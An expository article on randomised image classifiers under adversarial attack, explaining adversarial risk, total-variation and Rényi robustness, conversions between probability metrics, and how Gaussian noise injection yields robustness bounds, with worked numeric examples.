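# Randomised classifiers under adversarial attack: robustness measured by probability metrics, generalisation bounds and noise injection

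## Classifiers that answer at random, and what it means to attack them

A randomised classifier assigns labels to inputs and may give the same input different labels on different runs. For each input it has a probability distribution over the possible labels, and its answer is one draw from that distribution. Researchers are interested in such classifiers because a change to a picture too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel it. If a randomised classifier's distribution over labels shifts only slightly whenever the input shifts slightly, then no small change to the input can reduce its accuracy much on average, and one can prove a limit on the loss. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues developed this idea in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) and extended it in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*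 (2022).

The setting is supervised classification of images. Each image $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers between −1 and 1, and its correct label $y$ is one of $K$ labels. An unknown probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ produces the pairs $(x, y)$. A learning algorithm takes a training sample of $n$ such pairs and returns a classifier $h$, a rule that assigns a label to any image. In CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs, there are ten classes and each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $K = 10$ and $d = 3072$.

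The 0/1 loss on a single answer is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The *risk* $\mathcal{R}(h)$ is the expected loss on a fresh pair from $\mathcal{D}$, which is the probability of a wrong answer. Because $\mathcal{D}$ is unknown, the learner cannot compute the risk, but it can compute the *empirical risk* $\mathcal{R}_S(h)$, the average loss over the training sample.

### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

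Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make an image network err by adding a hardly perceptible perturbation, which they computed by maximising the network's prediction error. The same perturbation often worked on a second network with different training data. An input with such a change is an adversarial example. (Researchers on spam filters had met the problem earlier.)

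Adversarial examples are easy to produce. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), computes the gradient of the network's training loss with respect to the image and shifts every pixel value by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, used this method to attack a network with 89.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Shifting each pixel value by 1 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 reduced accuracy to 66.3%, and shifting by 2 reduced it to 56.4%.

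The problem is still open. *Position* (2025), a paper mainly about attacks on language models, describes progress as slow even on what it calls the "toy" problem of small perturbations, and attributes this partly to evaluations that lack rigour. The title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) states a theoretical result about convolutional networks, which long dominated image recognition.

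To prove anything, one has to say what counts as small. The usual choice is to let the attacker add any perturbation $\tau$ with $\|\tau\|_p \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the budget and $\|\cdot\|_p$ is one of a family of norms. Two of them matter most:

- The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length, $\|\tau\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \tau_i^2}$. The attacker has a total to spend and can spread it thin or pile it up.
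- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single entry in absolute value. The attacker can change every number in the image, each by at most $\alpha$.

The numerical values of the two budgets can't be compared directly. On CIFAR-10, with values from −1 to 1, one step of the 0-to-255 scale is about 0.008. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker shift all 3,072 values in an image by about 0.009, a little over one step each, or shift a single value by about 64 steps. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.06 lets the attacker shift every value by more than seven steps at once, a change with an $\ell_2$ length of about 3.3.

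Pinot and colleagues describe norms as surrogates for human perceptual distance, which has no formal definition. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) point out in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that real attackers need not stay inside a norm ball. A guarantee for a given $\alpha$ and norm covers only perturbations inside the corresponding ball.

### Randomised classifiers

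Formally, a randomised classifier is a map $m$ that sends each input $x$ to a probability distribution $m(x)$ over the $K$ labels. To get an answer, one draws $\hat{y} \sim m(x)$. The 0/1 loss extends in the obvious way, to the probability that the draw is wrong:

$$\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(m(x), y) = \Pr_{\hat{y} \sim m(x)}[\hat{y} \neq y] = 1 - m(x)_y,$$

where $m(x)_y$ is the probability that $m(x)$ gives to the correct label. If $m(x)$ puts 0.7 on "cat", 0.2 on "dog" and 0.1 on "frog", and the picture shows a cat, the loss is 0.3. The risk is again the average over fresh examples, $\mathcal{R}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(m(x), y)]$.

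A deterministic classifier $h$ fits this definition. Its distribution $m(x)$ puts probability 1 on the label $h(x)$ (a Dirac measure), and the loss is 0 or 1 as before. So any theorem about all randomised classifiers also holds for deterministic ones, though it may be uninformative for them.

In a randomised classifier, the reported label itself is random. Most neural networks compute $K$ scores that add up to one, but this does not make them randomised in any interesting sense, because the usual rule always reports the label with the top score. One way to make the label random is to add fresh random noise to the image before each prediction and feed the result to an ordinary network. Another is to keep several networks and pick one at random for each input.

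### Who moves first

Against a randomised classifier, "the attacker makes it err" could mean more than one thing, since the same attacked image may get a right answer now and a wrong one a second later. The definition of adversarial risk settles the matter by fixing an order of moves:

1. The defender fixes $m$. The attacker may know it completely, including the distribution of any noise.
2. The attacker sees $x$ and $y$ and chooses a perturbation $\tau$ within the budget.
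3. The classifier draws its answer from $m(x + \tau)$.

At step 2 the attacker knows the odds but not the outcome, so the best available move is the perturbation with the highest probability of error. Averaging over examples gives

$$\mathcal{R}^{\mathrm{adv}}(m; \alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ \sup_{\|\tau\|_p \le \alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim m(x+\tau)}\big[\mathbb{1}\{\hat{y} \neq y\}\big]\right].$$

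Here $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and the supremum (the largest value the attacker can reach or approach) is outside the expectation over the draw. For a defence that picks one of several networks, this assumes that the pick is independent of the input, so that no attacker can tamper with it, as Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) state in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*.

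*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the order of moves with an example whose inputs are points on a line. Half of the data sits at 0 with label "−", and a quarter sits at each of −1 and +1 with label "+". The attacker can move any point by at most 1. The classifier $f_1$ answers "+" to the left of −1/2 and "−" everywhere else, while $f_2$ answers "+" to the right of +1/2 and "−" everywhere else. Each gets one of the two "+" points wrong, so each has risk 1/4.

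Each classifier has risk 1 under attack. With $f_1$, for example, the attacker moves the point at 0 to −1, where $f_1$ answers "+", and the point at −1 to 0, where it answers "−". Even without an attack, $f_1$ misclassifies the point at +1.

Now suppose we toss a fair coin to choose between $f_1$ and $f_2$ for each prediction. The attacker can move left from 0 to fool $f_1$ or right to fool $f_2$, but no single position fools both. The attack on this point therefore works half the time if the attacker has to move before the toss, and every time if the attacker sees the result first.

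| Point | Share of data | Loss, no attack | Loss, attacker moves before the toss | Loss, attacker moves after the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, label "−" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| −1, label "+" | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| +1, label "+" | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |

The fourth column is the adversarial risk as defined above. The last column swaps the supremum and the expectation, which never lowers the value. The result is the average of the adversarial risks of $f_1$ and $f_2$, which is at least as large as the smaller of the two. So against an attacker who sees the draw, tossing a coin between the classifiers is never better than always using the more robust one. Any robustness gained from this kind of random choice depends on the attacker not knowing the draw.

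The gain also depends on the coin's odds. If the coin picks $f_1$ with probability $q$, the attacker at 0 targets the classifier more likely to be picked, and the loss there is $\max(q, 1-q)$, which is smallest for a fair coin. Dbouk and Shanbhag derive the same expression for any pair of classifiers at any data point where a single perturbation can fool either classifier but not both at once.

The adversarial risk depends only on the map $m$, which gives the probability of each answer at each input. In the last column, where the attacker moves after the draw, the outcome also depends on how the answers at neighbouring inputs vary together, and two mechanisms with the same $m$ can differ in that. Meunier and colleagues prove that an attacker facing a fixed classifier gains nothing by randomising, for example by choosing at random between left and right.

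The order may not match a real deployment, since the definition allows only one draw per attacked input. At the point 0 above, an attacker who can submit the same altered input ten times, with a fresh toss each time, gets at least one wrong answer with probability $1 - 2^{-10}$, or about 99.9%. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that randomness can help an attacker who persists.

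### Three gaps

Risk can be measured with or without an attack, and on the training sample or on unseen data, which gives four quantities. The theory concerns three differences between them. The *adversarial gap* is the adversarial risk minus the risk, for one classifier on the true distribution. The *generalisation gap* is the risk on unseen data minus the risk on the training sample (the empirical risk). The *adversarial generalisation gap* is the same difference for the adversarial risk.

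For the points on the line, suppose the coin flip selects $f_1$ with probability 0.8. Without an attack, the loss is 0 at the point 0, 0.2 at −1 and 0.8 at +1. Under attack, it is 0.8 at the point 0 and 1 at the other two. Suppose also that seven of the ten training points are at 0, two at −1 and one at +1.

| | Training sample | Unseen data |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Attack of size 1 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

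The adversarial gap is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. The generalisation gap is 0.25 − 0.12 = 0.13, and the adversarial generalisation gap is 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04. The last gap is small because the attacker succeeds nearly everywhere, both on the training sample and off it. A small adversarial generalisation gap means that the training sample gives a fair picture of performance under attack, even if that performance is poor.

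With images, by contrast, Pinot and colleagues note that the adversarial generalisation gap can be much larger than the ordinary one. They cite a simplified model by Schmidt and co-authors, in which the data come from a mixture of Gaussian distributions. In this model, a constant number of training examples is enough without an attacker, but an $\ell_\infty$ attacker raises the number needed to the order of $\sqrt{d}$.

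The adversarial generalisation gap equals the adversarial gap plus the generalisation gap, minus the increase in loss the attack causes on the training sample (here 0.65 + 0.13 − 0.74 = 0.04). That increase is never negative, because an attacker can always choose to do nothing. Upper bounds on the adversarial gap and the generalisation gap therefore add up to an upper bound on the adversarial generalisation gap.

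In practice, adversarial risk is harder to compute than risk without an attack. For inputs on a line, one can check every move, but for a neural network nobody can compute the supremum over all allowed moves exactly. Running an attack program measures only the damage that program does, so the true adversarial risk may be higher.

The original papers use different names for the adversarial gap, which is adversarial risk minus risk. In their 2019 paper, Pinot and colleagues title their second theorem "Adversarial generalization gap bound", but the theorem bounds the adversarial gap, which doesn't involve a training sample. The 2021 preprint of *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, by Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, calls this quantity the "risks' gap" in its theorems, and the abstract of the published version calls it the "adversarial gap".

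### Where the idea came from

Researchers used randomness as a defence before anyone could say what it guaranteed. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resized each image to a random size and padded it with zeros at random positions before passing it to an ordinary network. This gave 12,528 possible versions of each image, and the attacker could not know which one the network would receive. Combined with a network trained on attacked images, the method came second among 107 teams in a contest at the NIPS 2017 conference (*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, 2018). Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, credited part of the strength of their image transformations to "inherent randomness". Dhillon and colleagues kept a random subset of the activations at each layer, favouring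 the large ones, then set the rest to zero and scaled up the ones they kept. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, added a layer of Gaussian noise before every convolution, in both training and prediction, and averaged the scores from several noisy runs. They reported 86.1% accuracy against one strong attack on CIFAR-10, compared with less than 10% for an unprotected network.

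The evidence for these defences was experimental. Liu and colleagues argued mathematically that training with noise limits how fast the loss can change with the input, but their argument relies on a small-noise approximation and a convexity assumption, and it gives no guarantee for any particular image. Attacks that took the randomness into account later broke several of these defences. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) provided a theory, using tools from differential privacy, the study of how little one person's data can alter the output of a randomised computation. Its method, PixelDP, adds a noise layer to the network and derives a bound on accuracy that holds against any attack within the budget, known or unknown. PixelDP and its successor, randomised smoothing, run the noisy network many times to produce one stable label. In 2019, Pinot and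 colleagues objected that the experimental papers had not formally justified the kind of noise they used or the accuracy lost to it. They analysed the noisy network itself, with one draw per answer, and in 2022 they extended the analysis to all randomised classifiers and added bounds on the generalisation gap.

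## Robustness as a bound on the distance between output distributions

An attacker who moves an image from $x$ to $x + \tau$ changes the odds of each label from $m(x)$ to $m(x+\tau)$. Pinot and colleagues define robustness as a limit on that change. Let $D$ be some measure of the distance between two probability distributions. A randomised classifier $m$ is *$(\alpha, \epsilon)$-robust* with respect to $D$ if, for every input $x$ and every perturbation $\tau$,

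$$\|\tau\|_p \le \alpha \implies D\big(m(x), m(x+\tau)\big) \le \epsilon.$$

This condition does not include the correct label, so a classifier that ignores the image and picks a label uniformly at random meets it with $\epsilon = 0$. Pinot and colleagues left the label out because nobody knows the data distribution and a defender wants to check robustness before deployment. If $m(x)$ gives the correct label a high probability and $m(x+\tau)$ is close to $m(x)$, then $m(x+\tau)$ also gives that label a high probability.

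The condition has been described as local Lipschitzness. A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if its outputs never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between the inputs. A randomised classifier with this property is $(\alpha, L\alpha)$-robust for every $\alpha$. But a robust classifier need not be Lipschitz, because the limit $\epsilon$ is the same for all pairs of inputs within $\alpha$ of each other, however close they are. For example, the fair coin toss between $f_1$ and $f_2$ from the previous section answers "+" with probability 1/2 to the left of −1/2 and to the right of +1/2, and never in between. This probability jumps at ±1/2, so the classifier is not continuous and therefore not Lipschitz, yet the probability differs by at most 1/2 between any two inputs.

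If $D$ obeys the triangle inequality, the condition also limits change over longer distances. Two images at distance $r$ can be joined by $\lceil r/\alpha \rceil$ steps of length at most $\alpha$, where $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ means rounding up. The output distribution changes by at most $\epsilon$ per step, so the output distributions of the two images are within $\lceil r/\alpha \rceil\,\epsilon$ of each other.

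### Total variation distance

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$D_{TV}(\rho, \rho') = \sup_{Z} |\rho(Z) - \rho'(Z)|.$$

For a classifier, an event is a set of labels, such as "cat or dog". Suppose an attack changes the output for the earlier picture from $m(x) = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ for cat, dog and frog to $m(x+\tau) = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. The probability of "cat" falls by 0.2, those of "dog" and "frog" rise by 0.1 each, and that of "cat or dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.8. No event's probability changes by more than 0.2, so the TV distance is 0.2.

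Losses and gains must balance, so on a finite set of labels the TV distance is half the sum of the absolute changes, which is half the $\ell_1$ distance between the two probability vectors:

$$D_{TV}(m(x), m(x')) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m(x)_k - m(x')_k|.$$

In the example, this is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2. Some authors leave out the factor of one half, as Gibbs and Su (2002) warn in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, so their distances run from 0 to 2.

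Gibbs and Su also give an equivalent definition through couplings. A coupling is a way of drawing two labels, possibly dependent, so that the first follows $\rho$ and the second follows $\rho'$. The TV distance is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the two labels differ. In the example, the two distributions share 0.5 of "cat", 0.2 of "dog" and 0.1 of "frog", or 0.8 in total. A coupling that attains this minimum draws one label from the shared part with probability 0.8 and uses it for both. Otherwise, the first label is "cat" and the second is "dog" or "frog" with equal chances. The labels then differ with probability 0.2, compared with 0.57 for two independent draws.

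A randomised classifier is a deterministic function from images to vectors of $K$ non-negative numbers that sum to one. TV-robustness means that this vector moves by at most $2\epsilon$ in the $\ell_1$ norm when the image moves by at most $\alpha$. Drawing the label at random from the scores of a standard neural network makes the network a randomised classifier without any injected noise, and its robustness then depends on how steeply the scores change with the image. Noise injection is one way to limit this steepness, and the resulting $\epsilon$ depends only on the noise and $\alpha$.

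A small $\epsilon$ also restricts where a classifier can be confident. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.1$ for an $\ell_2$ budget of $\alpha = 0.5$. An image with probability 0.9 on "cat" and another with probability 0.9 on "dog" have output distributions at least 0.8 apart. Each step of length at most 0.5 changes the output distribution by at most 0.1, so moving from one image to the other takes at least eight steps, and the images must be more than 3.5 apart in $\ell_2$ distance.

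### Why deterministic classifiers drop out

The TV distance between two outputs of a deterministic classifier $h$ is 0 if the labels agree and 1 if they differ. Robustness with $\epsilon < 1$ therefore requires that no perturbation of length $\alpha$ or less changes the label anywhere in the input space.

The set of all images with values from −1 to 1 is a cube in $d$ dimensions, and the straight line between any two images stays inside it. For CIFAR-10, the longest such line has an $\ell_2$ length of $2\sqrt{3072}$, or about 110.9, so it can be divided into 222 steps of at most 0.5. The label cannot change at any step, so $h$ gives every image the same label. If $\epsilon$ is 1 or more, every classifier meets the condition, because the TV distance never exceeds 1. A randomised classifier can meet the condition with $\epsilon$ below 1 and still distinguish between images, because its output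 can shift gradually from mostly "cat" to mostly "dog".

The argument depends on applying the condition to the whole cube, including images that look like static. For deterministic classifiers, Pinot and colleagues start from a weaker definition, which requires the label to stay fixed only around data points that the classifier gets right. A deterministic classifier can satisfy this definition by placing its boundaries where there are no data.

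### Rényi divergence

TV depends on differences between probabilities, and the Rényi divergence on their ratios. For an order $\beta > 1$ and a finite set of labels,

$$D_\beta(\rho, \rho') = \frac{1}{\beta - 1} \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho'_k \left(\frac{\rho_k}{\rho'_k}\right)^{\beta}.$$

As $\beta$ approaches 1, this becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_k \rho_k \ln(\rho_k/\rho'_k)$. As $\beta$ tends to infinity, it becomes $\ln \max_k (\rho_k/\rho'_k)$, the logarithm of the largest ratio. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) prove in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* that the divergence never decreases as $\beta$ increases. It has no upper limit, and for $\beta \ge 1$ it is infinite when $\rho$ gives positive probability to a label that has zero probability under $\rho'$.

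For the cat picture at order 2, the sum is $0.7^2/0.5 + 0.2^2/0.3 + 0.1^2/0.2 = 1.163$, and its logarithm is 0.151. At infinite order only the largest ratio counts, 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, with logarithm 0.336. Swapping the two distributions changes the results:

| Order | $D_\beta(m(x), m(x+\tau))$ | $D_\beta(m(x+\tau), m(x))$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.085 | 0.092 |
| $\beta = 2$ | 0.151 | 0.188 |
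| $\beta = \infty$ | 0.336 | 0.693 |

The asymmetry does not matter in the definition of $(\alpha, \epsilon)$-robustness, because $x$ and $x+\tau$ both range over all inputs. Every pair therefore appears in both orders, and the larger of the two values must stay below $\epsilon$.

The lack of a triangle inequality matters more. Van Erven and Harremoës quote the formula $\beta(\mu_0 - \mu_1)^2/(2\sigma^2)$ for the divergence between two normal distributions with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$. Doubling the distance between the means quadruples the divergence, whereas a triangle inequality would allow it at most to double. One therefore cannot bound the divergence between the two ends of a walk by adding up $\epsilon$ over its steps, as one can with TV.

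Rényi-robustness also excludes more classifiers. The Rényi divergence between two different deterministic outputs is infinite, so a deterministic classifier must be constant to be Rényi-robust with a finite $\epsilon$. The coin toss between $f_1$ and $f_2$ is also excluded, because it outputs "+" half the time at −1 and never at 0. This makes the divergence infinite in one direction, although the TV distance is only 1/2. In general, if a classifier on the image cube is Rényi-robust with a finite $\epsilon$, any label that is possible for one image is possible for all of them.

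### From Rényi-robustness to TV-robustness

A small Rényi divergence forces a small TV distance. Suppose a classifier is $(\alpha, \epsilon)$-robust in the Rényi divergence of some order $\beta \ge 1$. Pinot and colleagues prove that its output distributions at any two inputs within $\alpha$ of each other then have a TV distance of at most $\epsilon'$, where $\epsilon'$ is the smaller of these two expressions:

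$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{3\sqrt{9 + 4\epsilon} - 9} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \frac{2}{e^{\epsilon+1} + 1}.$$

Both expressions come from known lower bounds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_1$. Write $t$ for the TV distance. The first bound is

$$D_1 \ge 2t^2 + \tfrac{4}{9}t^4,$$

which *Generalised Pinsker Inequalities* (2009) credits to Kullback. It is quadratic in $t^2$, and solving for $t$ gives the first expression. The second bound, due to Vajda, is

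$$D_1 \ge \ln\frac{1+t}{1-t} - \frac{2t}{1+t}.$$

The subtracted term is at most 1, so $D_1 + 1 \ge \ln\frac{1+t}{1-t}$, and solving for $t$ gives the second expression. Since $D_1 \le D_\beta$ for every $\beta \ge 1$, both results also hold for higher orders.

When $\epsilon$ is small, $\sqrt{9 + 4\epsilon}$ is approximately $3 + 2\epsilon/3$, and the first expression becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{2\epsilon} = \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{2}}.$$

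This is Pinsker's inequality, the best known result of its kind according to *On Pinsker's Type Inequalities and Csiszar's f-divergences. Part I*. The fourth-power term makes the first expression slightly smaller than Pinsker's bound at every $\epsilon > 0$. The second expression is useless for small $\epsilon$ because it is already 0.46 at $\epsilon = 0$, but it becomes the smaller of the two at about $\epsilon = 1.9$ and stays below 1 for every $\epsilon$.

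| Rényi $\epsilon$ | Pinsker, $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$ | First expression | Second expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.470 |
| 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.222 | 0.501 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.487 | 0.635 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.674 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.918 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 1.414 | 1.225 | 0.987 |

For the cat picture, the conversion loses little at order 1, where a divergence of 0.085 gives a limit of 0.205 on a TV distance of 0.200. The limit rises to 0.273 at order 2 and 0.403 at infinite order. It loosens because the proof replaces $D_\beta$ with the smaller $D_1$, discarding the extra information at high orders. At infinite order, a direct argument gives a tighter limit. If no event's probability can change by more than a factor of $e^\epsilon$ in either direction, the worst case is an event whose probability goes from $1/(1+e^\epsilon)$ to $e^\epsilon/(1+e^\epsilon)$. The TV distance is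 therefore at most $(e^\epsilon - 1)/(e^\epsilon + 1)$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ this is 0.05, less than a quarter of the 0.222 in the table.

The TV distance gives no general upper bound on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as the coin toss example shows. *On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2015) points out that this is because the TV distance is bounded and the divergence is not.

### Wasserstein, Hellinger and separation distances

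The step from Rényi to TV is an instance of a general rule that Pinot and colleagues call monotonicity. If two distances satisfy $D \le f(D')$ for all pairs of distributions, where $f$ is a non-decreasing function, then a classifier that is $(\alpha, \epsilon)$-robust with respect to $D'$ is $(\alpha, f(\epsilon))$-robust with respect to $D$. This holds because $D \le f(D') \le f(\epsilon)$ for any allowed perturbation. Every known inequality of this form between probability metrics therefore gives a robustness result. Pinot and colleagues use the rule to cover three more distances, with inequalities from Gibbs and Su for the Wasserstein and Hellinger distances and one of their own for the separation distance.

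The *Wasserstein distance* uses the distances between labels. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose cat and dog are 1 apart and frog is 3 from both. In the example, 0.1 of probability moves from cat to dog and 0.1 from cat to frog, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.4. The *Hellinger distance* compares the square roots of the probabilities. The *separation distance* is the largest relative shortfall of $\rho_k$ below $\rho'_k$, $\max_k (1 - \rho_k/\rho'_k)$. In the table below, the diameter is the largest distance between two labels, and $\epsilon'$ is the TV limit from the conversion formula.

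| Distance | Value in the example | Limit from TV-robustness | Limit from Rényi-robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0.4 | $\epsilon \times$ diameter | $\epsilon' \times$ diameter |
| Hellinger | 0.21 | $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ | $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ |
| Separation | 0.5 | none below 1 | $\epsilon$, if $\beta = \infty$ |

The bound on the separation distance relies on the divergence in both directions. In the example, the separation distance of 0.5 exceeds the infinite-order divergence in one direction (0.336) but not in the other (0.693). The Wasserstein result in the supplement to the 2019 paper divides by the diameter when it should multiply, as in the inequality it cites. The 2022 version is correct.

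With finitely many labels, the Wasserstein and Hellinger distances add little to the TV distance. Distinct labels are at least some minimum distance apart, so by the coupling definition the Wasserstein distance is at least that minimum times the TV distance. The Hellinger distance is never smaller than the TV distance, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Wasserstein-robustness and Hellinger-robustness are therefore TV-robustness with different constants. Separation belongs with the Rényi divergence, because reducing a label's probability from a tiny value to zero barely changes the TV distance but raises the separation distance to its maximum of 1.

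### Allowing the condition to fail on some inputs

The 2019 definition of Pinot and colleagues has a third parameter, $\gamma$. They draw an input $x$ from the data distribution and ask how likely it is that some allowed perturbation moves the output distribution by more than $\epsilon$. The classifier is $(\alpha, \epsilon, \gamma)$-robust if

$$\Pr_{x}\Big[\exists\, \tau \text{ with } \|\tau\| \le \alpha \text{ and } D\big(m(x+\tau), m(x)\big) > \epsilon\Big] \le \gamma.$$

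This generalises the prediction-change risk, defined earlier for deterministic classifiers as the share of inputs whose label an attacker can change. Deterministic classifiers are worth considering again, because with TV and $\epsilon < 1$ the condition means that an attacker can change the label of at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the data.

Setting $\gamma = 0$ exempts all inputs that never occur in the data, while the 2022 definition, which has no $\gamma$, exempts none. For example, the classifier $f_1$ changes its answer at −1/2, and the data are at −1, 0 and +1. With a budget of 1, an attacker can change the answer at −1 and 0, which hold three quarters of the data, so the smallest possible $\gamma$ is 3/4. With a budget of 0.4, the attacker cannot change the answer at any data point, so the smallest possible $\gamma$ is 0. At this budget $f_1$ still fails the 2022 definition, because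 the inputs −0.6 and −0.4 are less than 0.4 apart and get different labels.

The order of the two distributions also matters now, because $x$ comes from the data and $x+\tau$ may not. For the coin toss with a budget of 1, the Rényi divergence is infinite when $x = 0$, since the attacker can make a previously impossible answer possible. When $x$ is −1 or +1, the divergence is at most $\ln 2$ for every Rényi order. The coin toss is therefore Rényi-robust with $\epsilon = \ln 2$ and $\gamma = 1/2$.

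The same definition links robustness to privacy. In Mironov's *Rényi Differential Privacy* (2017), a randomised algorithm is private if the Rényi divergence between its output distributions on any two adjacent databases is at most $\epsilon$. In classical differential privacy, two databases are adjacent if they differ in one row. Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019), in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, replace adjacent databases with inputs at most $\alpha$ apart. Rényi-robustness with $\gamma = 0$ is then the same as Rényi privacy, except possibly on inputs of probability zero. They suggest that defence designers can borrow noise mechanisms from the privacy literature, and that tests for adversarial robustness might, with small changes, help check privacy.

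The main theorems of 2019 and the 2022 definition omit $\gamma$. Injected noise limits the change in the output distribution at every input, so no exceptions are needed. A positive $\gamma$ would also weaken any accuracy guarantee by up to $\gamma$, and estimating it would require samples from the data distribution and a way to verify that no perturbation around each sample violates the bound.

### Which distance to use

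In 2019, Pinot and colleagues judged distances by three criteria: how naturally they fit the task, how many other distances they bound, and how easy they are to compute. They considered total variation (TV) distance the best fit for classification but hard to compute. They preferred the Rényi divergence, which bounds TV and is easy to calculate for Gaussian noise and related families.

By 2022 the computational objection to TV was much weaker. Pinot and colleagues list a detailed TV-based analysis among the advances over their earlier paper, and they use an exact formula for the TV distance between two Gaussians with the same covariance. They also note that bounding TV through the Rényi divergence is not always tight. For two Gaussians with means one standard deviation apart, $D_1$ is 0.5 and the conversion gives an upper bound of 0.487 on the TV distance, but the exact value is 0.383. They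 leave open whether TV and the Rényi divergence are more appropriate than other distances.

Gibbs and Su suggest choosing a metric by its interpretation in the problem, its theoretical properties and the techniques available for bounding it. The case for TV on interpretation is strong, because the 0/1 loss is the probability of an event and so can never rise by more than the TV distance. The largest change in the probability of any single label would be an even closer fit. It equals TV with up to three labels, but can be smaller with four. For example, if the probabilities go from (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4), each label changes by 0.3 and the TV distance is 0.6.

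However, the single-label measure has the flaw that merging labels can increase it. If the first two labels are breeds of cat and the last two are breeds of dog, and we report only the species, the probability of "cat" falls from 0.8 to 0.2. This change of 0.6 is double the distance measured on the breeds. Further processing of the outputs can never increase TV or the Rényi divergence, a property known as the data processing inequality. A proof that starts from noise on the image and ends with a label needs this property, because everything the network does to the noisy image is further processing.

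The Rényi divergence gives a more useful bound than TV distance when errors are rare or there are many draws. Suppose the probability of a wrong answer is 0.001. An infinite-order divergence of 0.1 keeps it below 0.0012 under attack, while the corresponding TV limit of 0.05 allows it to reach 0.051. For independent draws, Rényi divergences add up exactly, as van Erven and Harremoës show. If one draw has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.02, then 25 draws have 0.5, and converting that total limits the TV distance between the two sets of 25 answers to 0.487. Converting first gives 0.1 per draw, which adds up to 2.5 over 25 draws and sets no limit, because TV distance cannot exceed 1. The Rényi divergence would therefore be the better choice for analysing attackers who can submit the same image repeatedly.

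When some mistakes are worse than others, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow rather than for a cyclist, the Wasserstein distance can reflect this by placing labels further apart if confusing them is worse. TV-robustness still bounds this distance, but the bound treats every change of label as if it were the worst one.

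## How injected noise produces the bound

Pinot and colleagues turn an ordinary deterministic network into a robust randomised classifier without changing anything inside the network. Each prediction takes three steps:

1. An image $x$ arrives, possibly after an attack.
2. The classifier draws a fresh noise vector $\eta$, whose $d$ entries are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and adds it to the image.
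3. A fixed network $h$ labels the noisy image, and the classifier reports $h(x+\eta)$.

The noisy image follows the Gaussian distribution $\mathcal{N}(x, \sigma^2 I)$, a round cloud centred on $x$. The probability that $m(x)$ gives to "cat" is the share of this cloud that $h$ labels "cat". An attack moves the centre of the cloud to $x+\tau$ without changing its shape. If $\tau$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and a noisy image in the overlap gets the same label whichever cloud it came from. The proof measures the distance between the two clouds, then shows that the network cannot increase it.

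### The data processing inequality

The second part of the proof is the data processing inequality. Let $h\#\rho$ stand for the distribution of $h(z)$ when $z$ follows $\rho$. For TV, and for the Rényi divergence of any order used here, every function $h$ satisfies

$$D(h\#\rho,\ h\#\rho') \le D(\rho, \rho').$$

For TV, the proof uses the coupling definition, which lets us draw the two noisy images jointly so that they differ with probability $D_{TV}(\rho, \rho')$. Whenever the images are identical, $h$ gives them the same label, so the labels differ with at most that probability.

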